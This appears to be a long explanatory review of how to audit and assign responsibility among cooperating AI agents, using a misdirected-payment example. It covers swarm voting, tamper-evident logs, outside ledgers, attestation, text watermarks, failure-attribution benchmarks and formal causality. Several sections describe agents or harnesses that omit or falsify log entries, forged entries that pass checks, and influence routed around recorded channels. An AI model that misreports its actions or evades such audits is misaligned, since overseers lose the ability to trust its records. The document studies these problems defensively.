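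The new swarm also estimates how much of a floor is white, and the true answer is 25 per cent. A smart contract averages the robots' estimates, so this part is a merging rule. If eight robots reported 25 per cent and four reported zero, the result would be 16.7 per cent, which no robot reported. An auditor with the individual estimates could recalculate the average without the four zeros to see their effect.

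The robots then vote on which members to expel. A vote begins when at least half the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, have proposed one. Each eligible robot submits a list of suspects, and the contract expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists and receives at least five votes. A newcomer can vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates. The researchers compared requirements of one and ten estimates.

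They ran three simulated experiments, each starting with 12 robots and lasting an hour, with ten runs per setting. Across the experiments, the ten-estimate rule expelled fewer honest robots and caught about as many or more Byzantine ones. The hardest test began with an honest swarm and added only Byzantine robots, two for every robot expelled. The Byzantine share peaked at 80 per cent under the ten-estimate rule and 100 per cent under the one-estimate rule. By the end, it had fallen below a third under the ten-estimate rule but stayed high under the other. The researchers added no Byzantine robots in the last 15 minutes, which made recovery easier.

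There is much less evidence from real robots. Zakir and colleagues repeated the hardest test with them, starting with eight in an arena of one square metre, but ran each of the four settings only once. The swarm's size changed in roughly the same way as in the simulations.

The ledger records which robots proposed a vote, which voted for an expulsion, and under which rule. It doesn't record their reasons, because the design lets each robot keep its method of detecting suspects private. In the tests, three or more near-identical estimates counted as a sign of collusion, so honest robots became suspects as they converged on the right answer. If the swarm expelled one of them, the ledger would correctly identify which robots voted against it, but an investigator would need other evidence to show that the votes were wrong.

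The robots also maintain the blockchain themselves, and only the original members may add blocks to it. If Byzantine robots vote out enough of those members, the chain can stall, and the record stops when an investigator would most want it. A public blockchain run by outsiders would avoid this, but the robots would need a connection to it.

### Who chose the combining rule?

The robots in that study could not change the voting rules, which the researchers had fixed beforehand. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article by Burak Oktenli about drones in Ukraine, argues that such rules largely settle where responsibility can later lie. It describes three ways of combining drones' decisions:

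- A small group attacks only when every drone's own targeting threshold is met. Investigators can trace responsibility fairly easily, because people confirmed each step and the system recorded it.
- A large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets. Responsibility spreads over the whole group, and no single drone's conduct reveals whether the attack was lawful.
- One drone leads and the others follow. The decision is easy to locate, but an enemy who misleads the leader misleads every follower. An investigator must then ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

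Engineers and commanders choose among these arrangements long before an attack. If the design did not require a human decision at some point, nobody can find one there afterwards. According to the article, lawyers should therefore examine the combining rule during the legal review that states must carry out before they use a new weapon.

The categories are somewhat loose. The large operation is defined by what counts as success rather than by a rule for deciding whether to attack. The article's opening example, a Ukrainian strike on Russian airbases with about 100 drones in June 2025, reportedly had a separate pilot for each drone, so it involved no automatic combining rule. Still, the main point applies well to Dana's company. Somebody there decided that two approvals were enough and that all the checkers would read the planner's copy of the invoice. Those choices did more to let the payment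 through than any single vote, but a log of the payment probably wouldn't include them.

A designer could reply that choosing a rule is different from choosing all its consequences. The article cites Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the peace institute SIPRI, on how hard it is to foresee an autonomous system's conduct when a commander commits to using it. Swarms are even harder to predict. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers normally treat emergent behaviour as a bug, whereas swarm designers want it. Swarms also typically involve chance, so the same rule can produce different results.

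This is a good reason not to treat a designer as having chosen a particular harmful result, but a weaker excuse for launching a system without knowing its limits. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes an intermediate condition under which at least one responsible person or institution must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it might have. An investigator could check this using test reports, risk assessments and the name of whoever approved the rule. Whether the law would then hold that person liable is a separate question.

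False inputs are a risk for swarms too. The Lieber Institute article warns that an enemy could distort the drones' shared picture of their surroundings over several weeks without making their records inconsistent.

### Behaviour that nobody decided on

Suppose Dana's company and forty others each instruct their payment agents to pay invoices on the last permitted day, and to wait a little longer when cash is short. Each late payment leaves another company short of cash, so its agent delays too, and eventually a small supplier goes bankrupt. Every agent followed a reasonable instruction, so an auditor could read forty-one complete and accurate logs without finding a decision to bankrupt the supplier.

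Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), calls such a pattern a negative emergent norm. The pattern persistently breaks a stated rule for the group, although no individual agent's policy contains the violation. The system can detect this only if somebody has written such a rule, for example a limit on average payment delays.

Alqithami's proposed ledger stores a short entry for each step an agent takes, with hashes of what the agent observed and did, and seals the entries in a hash tree. It then draws arrows between events using a statistical test of whether one agent's past events help predict another's later ones. Du and Chen's Audita instead bases its arrows on agents' signed statements about why they acted. If two agents react to the same news and one reacts sooner, the statistical test may link them even though neither influenced the other.

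To divide responsibility for an event, the system finds every path of arrows that leads to it from an agent's action. A path with k arrows has a weight of 0.8 to the power k, so closer influences count for more:

agent's score = total weight of that agent's paths ÷ total weight of all agents' paths

If one agent has a single path of one arrow (0.8) and another has a single path of two arrows (0.64), their scores are 56 and 44 per cent. The scores always add up to 100 per cent, even if the main cause lies outside the system.

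When violations rise above their usual level, the system raises an alarm and penalises the agents with the highest recent scores. It can also patch an agent's policy so that it stops choosing the forbidden action. Alqithami's main theorem gives an upper limit on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

limit = aH ÷ (pH − g)

Here a is the rate of false alarms, H is the number of steps a penalty lasts, p is the penalty per step, and g is the most that hostile agents can gain per step. The theorem assumes that the network loses no more than a fifth of the records and delays the rest only briefly, that each agent communicates with a limited number of others, that agents change their behaviour less and less over time, and that the supervisor can impose penalties larger than the gain. Replacing an agent's language model every few months would break the assumption that changes in behaviour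 diminish.

The limit can also be too high to rule anything out. The theorem requires only that pH exceed g, even slightly. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, penalties that last 25 steps and a margin of 1, the formula gives a limit of 1.25, but the share of steps with a violation can never exceed 1.

Alqithami tested the system in 87,480 simulated runs of two simple games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common pot. Compared with ordinary learning agents, it reduced violations in 96 per cent of the settings, by a median of 11.9 per cent. In one standard setting with 50 agents, the violation rate fell only from 75 to 63 per cent. The benefit shrank as the group grew, to 1.5 per cent with 500 agents, or 4.1 per cent when some of the agents were hostile.

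When Alqithami tested the parts separately in the resource game, penalties alone made almost no difference, although the theorem is about penalties. Nearly all the improvement came from patching agents' policies. That improvement disappeared when the system could not attribute responsibility, presumably because it could no longer identify which agents to patch. Blocking the forbidden action prevented every violation, so the elaborate system makes most sense where no such block is possible.

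The simulations used a plain log without signatures, so they tested the attribution of responsibility but not the protection of the evidence. Attribution worked very well on one measure. When a tenth of the agents were hostile and the system produced a score, the agent with the highest score was hostile 97 per cent of the time. But Alqithami had planted the hostile agents, so there was a right answer to find. The late payments example has no right answer, and the test offers little evidence that a score of 56 per cent for one company's agent would mean anything.

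## Events the log never recorded

In the late-payment example, all forty-one logs were complete, but an auditor can rarely assume this. Suppose Dana's payer also sends 9,000 euros to an unknown account, and the harness writes no entry for it. The existing entries are genuine, every hash matches, and the latest hash agrees with the copy the company deposited elsewhere that evening. These checks establish that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them (integrity), but not that the harness wrote an entry for every relevant event (completeness).

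Financial auditors test both occurrence (the events in the books really happened) and completeness (the books include every event), a distinction Zhao takes from the auditing standard ISA 315. To test completeness, an auditor starts from an outside source, such as a confirmation from a third party, and looks for the matching entry in the books. An agent's log often can't be tested this way, because only the harness recorded the action.

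### Why a clean log cannot prove compliance

Zhao examines claims about many actions, such as the claim that every email with an attachment that an agent sent outside a firm in March complied with the firm's policy. Before anyone opens the records, the auditor and the firm should agree on which version of the policy applies, which actions and period the claim covers, which records would decide it, who writes those records, and how the auditor will reach a verdict. A claim like "Our agent is safe" is too vague for them to settle these points.

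| Verdict | When a sound auditor can give it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows that the records include every action the claim covers, and every one complied |
| Contradicted | The records prove that at least one of those actions broke the policy |
| Undecidable | In all other cases; the auditor names the record that is missing |

Zhao proves that a sound auditor, meaning one who never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one, can never return "supported" if they have only the firm's own log. The proof assumes that the firm may leave actions out of its log but never invents any.

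1. In one possible history, the agent sends emails A and B, both with valid approval. The log contains A and B.
2. In another, the agent sends A and B and then C, which nobody approved. It leaves C out, so the log again contains only A and B.
3. The auditor sees the same evidence in both cases and must therefore reach the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
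5. A sound auditor must therefore return "undecidable".

Signatures, a hash chain and an anchor don't change this, because they cover only the entries the agent wrote, and those are identical in both histories. The auditor needs a record that would differ between the two histories, such as the log of a mail gateway that every email has to pass through.

This is a strict standard. Professional auditors also use samples and tolerate small errors, which Zhao leaves aside. An auditor might reasonably trust a log because outsiders have tested the software that writes it. But a thousand clean entries are weak evidence by themselves, because an agent that omitted its violations would also produce a clean log.

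A single proven violation refutes the claim, however many other emails complied. In Zhao's case, email tx-23 had a click in the chat interface but no grant from the authorisation server, so it contradicts the March claim even if other records are missing. The auditor still needs the server's complete list of grants, because without it, the grant might have been made and its record lost. The server's log for the hour of another email, tx-31, disappeared when the firm moved its storage, so the verdict on that email is undecidable. The lost log is a separate finding against the firm.

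The same case shows how an outside record can reveal a gap without explaining it. The agent's log is signed, passes every check, and contains three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log doesn't cover, somebody may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no grant for the fourth email. Zhao calls this email undecidable until another record shows who sent it. The gateway's record could have done so if it had included the program that made the connection.

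Zhao has not yet tested the method on a real system.

### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when only the harness keeps a record. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did.

A language model first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and cited the file and line behind each verdict. None of the sixteen kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three had logs that only accept additions, but that same software wrote them. The other thirteen had no such log. A second model, from another vendor, also found no framework that passed.

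The researchers then gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain and made it write false logs while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because the harness falsified the entries before hashing them.

Logs can also lose events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls. Among 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

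For the main experiment, the five harnesses worked on fourteen coding tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark. The researchers then copied 115 logs and removed, added or rewrote one passage in each copy, for example by reporting a failed test as passed. They used only careful changes, which a strong model could not reliably spot even with the original and the copy side by side. Each reader then judged single logs without seeing the other version.

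| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Clean logs judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet 5 performed best overall but missed half the altered logs. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged about two in five clean logs as altered. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether the aider logs were faithful, Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. A stronger model might notice more of the clumsy changes, but it can't detect a change that leaves the rest of the log consistent.

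The logs still helped the three models diagnose faults. The models correctly named the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs with a log, and in 17 per cent or less with only the final code. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words. An AI auditor may therefore reach the right conclusion but misjudge how well the evidence supports it.

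### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points that a harness can't avoid. One part of the ledger recorded every model request and reply, and the other recorded every program started and every file changed on the machine. The harness could not write to either part.

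Software then compared the log with the ledger in both directions. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted by the harness, and anything found only in the log had been invented or rewritten by it. Dana's company could compare the payer's log with the bank's list of payments in the same way, to find payments that were never logged and logged payments that were never made.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean logs flagged by mistake |
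|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 37 false alarms arose because a harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, such as the output of the last tool it runs. The software has to exempt such text, and the researchers added exemptions after seeing these logs, so the lower figure of one false alarm makes the software look more accurate than it is. For the GPT-5.5 test they fixed every rule before the first run, so its result of zero false alarms is much more convincing. The comparison did report gaps in 15 of those 84 logs, but these were real, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls again.

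The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write fake log entries that would pass the check. New text failed in all 65 attempts. Copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log worked all 35 times, because the software only checked whether the ledger contained that sentence. In Dana's case, a copied approval could count as an extra vote. A one-line fix allowed each ledger entry to account for only one log entry. It stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

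A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of model traffic contained the false result too. The other half of the ledger recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit code exposed the tampering in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

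All this depends on an honest operator, because a company that controls both the log and the ledger could rewrite them together. Dai and colleagues therefore checked the ledger against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched exactly, and comparing the log with these copies instead of the ledger gave the same findings.

That works well for model traffic if the provider keeps its copies and releases them. It doesn't cover the programs and files on the operator's machine, which the provider never sees. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has no outside provider. The tests also involved only one operator and short coding tasks, so they offer little evidence about long projects in which agents from several companies work together.

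### Where a second writer can sit

Other researchers have proposed second writers at different points, each of which has a different view of events.

| Position | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | What the harness did with a reply |
| Gateway | Calls that have to pass through it | Calls by another route, and work on the agent's own machine |
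| Operating system | Programs, files and network traffic on one machine | Events on other machines |
| Counterparty | Requests it received and its responses | Everything that didn't involve it |

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts a gateway where agents get their credentials. An agent can't use an outside service until the gateway signs the call, so the gateway can record every such call, including those it refuses. Each signed call also carries the latest hash of the gateway's log, which gives the receiving service evidence if someone later rewrites the log. The harness can report actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, but the log labels them as reported by the harness. The gateway also sends a signed signal at regular intervals, called a heartbeat, so an administrator who switches it off leaves a visible gap.

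*HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel, so if someone later removes event 57, the sequence jumps from 56 to 58. An action on a channel without a recorder never gets a number, so its absence from the log leaves no gap.

**Operating systems.** *AgentSight* (2025) observes an agent's encrypted network traffic and the requests that programs make to the operating system. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses eBPF to track the programs that an agent starts and the files they touch. It treats the agent's software as untrustworthy but assumes that nobody has taken over the kernel. This is a sensible defence against a faulty or manipulated agent,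 but it is weaker against a dishonest company, which controls the kernel on its own machines.

*Notarized Agents* describes Sello, a system in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The owner later collects the receipts and compares them with the agent's account of its actions. The agent can't redirect the receipts to someone else, because the owner's encryption key is part of the signed token that the agent presents. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time to send it to the log.

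If the agent calls no services, there are no receipts, and the owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. A service could also conspire with the operator to issue false receipts. Even with honest services, whoever runs the public log could return ten receipts and hold back another ten, and the ten returned would still pass their checks. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log or have services publish to several logs. A bigger problem is that services have little reason to take part, and the paper puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

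For payments, the obvious counterparty is the bank, which already keeps records for its own reasons and has no stake in the dispute between Dana's company and the supplier. Its statement would show the unlogged 9,000 euros, but not which account number the planner read on the invoice. The counterparty for the invoice is the supplier, which has a stake in which number it was.

### What attested hardware adds

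A company that runs its own gateway can change the gateway's software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the example of an operator that swaps the model or disables a safety filter. The log can still be well-formed and correctly signed, because the altered software supplies every field in it.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where code can run without interference from the rest of the machine. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware hashes that code and signs the hash. An outsider can compare the signed hash with the hash of the published version to check whether the operator is running the program it claims to run.

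The Agent Flight Recorder misses any action that bypasses its gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, though they have not built this. Outsiders would then no longer have to trust the operator's claim that the recorder was on. However, someone could still steal the attestation key, or the agent could find a route that avoids the protected software.

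*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for safety filters. A published program runs in the protected area and passes all of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the filter. The hardware then signs a hash of the user's request and the response. The user can confirm that the response went through the filter, and the developer can keep the agent's own code private.

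Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the person checking must also know what the attested code does. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without reporting them, and that attesting each run does not link the records of several agents. It also notes that this kind of protection is usually unavailable for models that companies use through a cloud service.

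With an attested payment gateway, Dana's company could show that the gateway logs every payment it handles. The company would also have to show that the bank accepts instructions only from that gateway. Otherwise the payer could send the 9,000 euros through the bank's ordinary website, and the gateway's log would be intact but would not include the payment.

### Influence outside the recorded channel

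A record can contain every payment and still omit what led an agent to make one. Without sending the payer agent any message, the planner agent might change an account number in a shared supplier file that the payer later reads. Du and Chen's Audita, which traces responsibility through signed messages, assumes that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel.

Du and Chen measured what happens when this assumption fails. In a simulation, they moved 31 per cent of the coordination between agents off the recorded channel. Audita missed 0.157 of responsibility as a result, but it never assigned an agent too much responsibility in any of 1,200 trials.

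A finding of innocence therefore holds only on the recorded evidence. The figure of 0.157 also shouldn't be applied to other systems, because the researchers knew which messages they had hidden, while a real auditor wouldn't know how many were missing. One private instruction to change an account number could matter more than a hundred routine messages.

Deleting a message from the record is less damaging than never recording it. If later messages cite the deleted one, its hash remains in them, and Audita can report a range for an agent's responsibility instead of a single number. In 450 tests with deletions, the range always included the true value. A message that was never recorded leaves no hash, so Audita doesn't widen the range to account for it.

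### Identifying agents from their text

Sometimes the logs are gone and only the agents' text survives, perhaps because somebody copied it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each part.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes these scores, so that the agent chooses certain tokens a little more often. The favoured tokens change with the preceding text, which makes the pattern hard to see. An auditor who holds all the keys can calculate how well each one fits a stretch of text:

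agent's score = average fit between the agent's key and the tokens in the stretch

The researchers used stretches of 64 tokens. The agent with the highest score is the likely author, and a lasting change in the scores suggests that another agent took over.

In marked text from groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent without names or logs. A statistical method that compared unmarked text with a typical profile of each agent correctly assigned 73 to 77 per cent. The marks therefore helped, but much of the text could be attributed from the agents' writing styles alone.

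A harder test used Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs in which people have labelled the agent at fault. A language model had to name that agent, first with the agents' names in the transcript and then without them. It read each transcript all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly halving the section that might contain the error.

| How the model read the transcript | Names present, no marks | Names present, marks | Names removed, no marks | Names removed, marks |
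|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 33.1% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 42.7% | 0% | 22.0% |

The marks made little difference while the names were present. When the researchers removed the names, the marks restored roughly half of the lost accuracy, but the model still named the wrong agent more than three-quarters of the time. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable to establish fault. The test also combines two sources of error, since the model can be wrong about who wrote a passage or about whether that passage caused the failure.

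The method works only if every agent has marked its text. Rewriting weakens the marks. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text had a similar effect. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge marks. Anyone who obtained the planner's key could presumably write text that appears to come from the planner.

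Marks would help little with Dana's payment, because a checker's one-word approval is much too short to identify its author and a bank transfer contains no generated prose. Nian and colleagues also note in *Auditable Agents* that this kind of recovery can't repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a policy. If the payer's log were lost, an auditor would do better to start with the bank.

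## Working out which agents caused the outcome

Suppose the auditor has the supplier's signed invoice with the wrong account number, the three votes, the planner's instruction and the bank's statement. These records show that 48,000 euros went to the wrong account and which agents handled the payment, but not which of those agents affected the outcome.

### Asking a model to name the culprit

The quickest method is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers mostly test this method on Who&When, a set of labelled failures that Nian, Cao and colleagues also used for their text marks. It contains 184 failed runs, of which 126 average about nine steps and the other 58 average about 52. Each label gives one agent and one decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

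In 2025, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time, according to Du and Chen. Newer systems do much better. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a small model trained on failures that the researchers created by inserting faults into runs and replaying runs with corrections. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces handoffs and repeated details, such as an account number, back through the log, so that a judge reads mainly the steps that led to the result. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like. It then selects the 20 per cent of steps in a failed run that fit this pattern worst and passes them, with their neighbouring steps, to a judge.

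Who&When records only what each agent produced. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that also records what each agent received. They let an AI agent search the log for evidence, and in one version the agent could also rerun the system to test possible causes.

| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
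| Best methods in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer, in the DuoTrace comparison | Who&When | 63.6% | 32.1% |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DuoTrace with an existing judge | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Searching agent | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Searching agent that can rerun the system | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

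These results come from different papers and different judge models, so small gaps between them mean little. Even the best system misses the decisive step in half the Who&When cases, and long logs are harder. In LongRCA, where runs average 156 steps, CoLFA came within five steps of the right one only 36 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues also made the Who&When test easier by giving their judge the correct answer to each task, though they didn't do this for LongRCA. Without the correct answer, the searching agent's scores on TraceElephant fell to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent.

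Better logs helped more than reruns did. When Chen and colleagues hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the searching agent found the right step in 17 per cent of cases, down from 30 per cent with the full log. They also estimate that for at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone. An operator who logs only outputs may therefore gain more from also logging inputs than from using a better judge.

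### What a good score can hide

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a language model's internal activations as the model read a log. The network found the right step in 91.4 per cent of cases on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, after training on other examples from that benchmark. When they trained it on a separate dataset, it scored 45.4 and 33.3 per cent on the two parts of Who&When, and 35.7 and 27.0 per cent on two parts of TraceElephant.

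*Who&When Pro* creates each of its 12,326 failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. Every failure therefore has a definite culprit, and a neural network can learn to recognize the inserted errors. An investigator of a real loss can't count on there being a definite culprit, or on the error being of a kind that a network has learned to recognize.

A judge can also score well without reading the log. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. A simple rule, always naming the last step, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time in their tests. In Dana's case, this rule would blame the payer, whatever the log contained. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting only how far a method beats the best such rule. Several published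 methods still show a clear advantage after this correction, though not on failures where the agent gave up.

In most of the failures the researchers examined, an agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. They could verify a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent). For the rest, they followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step.

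Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that someone who only reads a finished log can't tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. They want anyone who blames an earlier event to rerun the agents from that point with the event changed.

### When one name is the wrong answer

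Even careful annotators disagree about which agent and which step caused a failure. In Chen and colleagues' first round of annotation, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore keeps several experts' answers and reasons for each failure.

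Part of the disagreement comes from how the responsible agent is defined. Under the Who&When rule, Dana's auditor would blame the supplier's agent, because correcting the invoice is the earliest change that would have saved the money. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching an error and missed it, they blame that agent. If the checkers' job included checking account numbers, the auditor using this rule would blame whichever checker happened to vote second, because the second approval made the payment inevitable.

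That answer is arbitrary because the payment had more approvals than the rule required, so no single checker could have stopped it. Single labels also work poorly for two other patterns.

In an example of preemption, the bank rejects the payer's transfer order, and a different agent's order then moves the money. The rejected order may look just as incriminating in the log, but it had no effect.

An agent can contribute to an outcome by failing to act. Suppose Dana's company runs a monitoring agent that must freeze payments to unknown accounts, and the agent does nothing when such a payment is made. The log contains no suspicious entry from the agent, although one message from it would have prevented the loss.

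Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of failures in the Who&When dataset, an agent with a supervisory role, such as a verifier, stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the agent labelled as responsible. In their own tests on maths problems, 138 of 145 failures were caused jointly by one agent that made an error and another that failed to apply the rule that would have filtered it out.

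### Actual cause

Dana's three checkers all approved a payment that needed only two approvals. Their approvals clearly contributed to the payment, but a common-sense test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, fails to show this. If any one checker had not approved, the other two approvals would have been enough, so the test counts none of the checkers as a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of actual cause that handles such cases. It starts with a model, which is a list of events and a rule for how each depends on the others. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise, the rule for the vote is

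the payment goes through if a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2

Under Halpern's modified version from 2015, which Du and Chen use, a set of events X is an actual cause of outcome Y if:

- X and Y both happened.
- There is a set W of other events, possibly empty, such that changing X while holding W as it actually was would have prevented Y.
- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

The payment still goes through if one of the three approvals is removed, but fails if two are removed. Any pair of approvals is therefore an actual cause, with W empty, and each checker's approval is in two of these pairs.

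The set W matters when one agent backs up another. Suppose a backup payer sends the money only if the payer has not. Without the payer's order, the backup would have paid, so the money would have moved either way. The order was still a cause, because the backup in fact sent nothing, and if the auditor holds that fact fixed and removes the order, no money moves.

### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how close an event came to being decisive. If k other changes would have been needed before the event became decisive, its degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (k + 1). Du and Chen write the same quantity as

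degree = 1 ÷ (number of events in X + number of events in W)

With three approvals, X contains two events and W none, so each checker's degree is 1/2. If only two checkers had approved, removing either approval would have stopped the payment, so those two would each have a degree of 1 and the checker who voted no would have 0. The payer with a backup has a degree of 1/2, because X and W contain one event each.

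The degrees need not add up to one. The three checkers' degrees sum to 1.5, and with only two approvals the sum is 2. A degree measures how close one agent was to being decisive, so it is not a share of the loss. If two checkers each had a degree of 1 and had to repay 48,000 euros multiplied by that degree, the company would get its money back twice.

For a simple vote, each approver's degree is

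1 ÷ (approvals − approvals required + 1)

If a payment needs two approvals and gets ten, each approver's degree of responsibility is only 1/9. A company could therefore reduce every checker's degree by adding more checkers, even if they were all equally careless. A low degree means that others would have let the payment through anyway, which is not a good excuse for failing to read the invoice.

An agent's degree is the highest that any of its messages receives. Splitting one approval into several messages therefore doesn't change it.

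### Dividing a total with Shapley values

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, do divide a total. If the contributing events are added one at a time, one of them completes a set that is enough for the outcome. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which its event is the one that does so. Here are both measures for the payment, counting only the supplier's invoice and the votes.

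| Agent | Degree, three approvals | Shapley value, three approvals | Degree, two approvals | Shapley value, two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Each approving checker | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Checker who voted no | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Shapley values always add up to one here, which is convenient for splitting a bill, but an agent's value depends on what else is on the list. If the list contains only the three checkers, each has a value of 1/3. Adding the supplier's invoice halves that to 1/6, although the checkers did nothing differently, while their degrees stay at 1/2.

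A simpler method is to change one step at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that reruns a step many times and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. Changing only one of Dana's three approvals would produce no shift, so the software also estimates Shapley values for steps that act together.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

In Audita, signed messages and citations form a graph of who acted on what. Audita combines degrees of responsibility with a check on each agent's duties. The auditor first states the outcome as a condition that software can test, such as "money left for an account that does not belong to the supplier." Audita then gathers every certified message from which citations lead to that outcome and uses them to answer four questions.

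1. Did the message's effect arrive? Audita drops a message if its intended effect never happened or never contributed to the outcome. A transfer order that the bank rejected drops out here.
2. Would removing it have changed the outcome? Audita searches for the smallest sets of messages that pass the test for an actual cause and calculates the degrees. It treats a required action that never happened, such as a missing freeze order, as an event of its own.
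3. Does replay confirm this? Audita reruns the incident without the suspected messages. It reports a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a margin fixed in advance.
4. Did the agent breach a duty? Audita compares the agent's conduct with a list of registered duties. Software must be able to check each duty from the agent's own messages and the inputs it received. Neither the correct answer to the task nor another agent's accusation counts.

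An agent is culpable in Du and Chen's sense if it breached a duty and also has a degree above zero. For Dana's payment, with some invented duties, the result might look like this:

| Agent | Degree | Registered duty | Breach? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent | 1 | Copy the account number from the supplier's records | Yes | Culpable |
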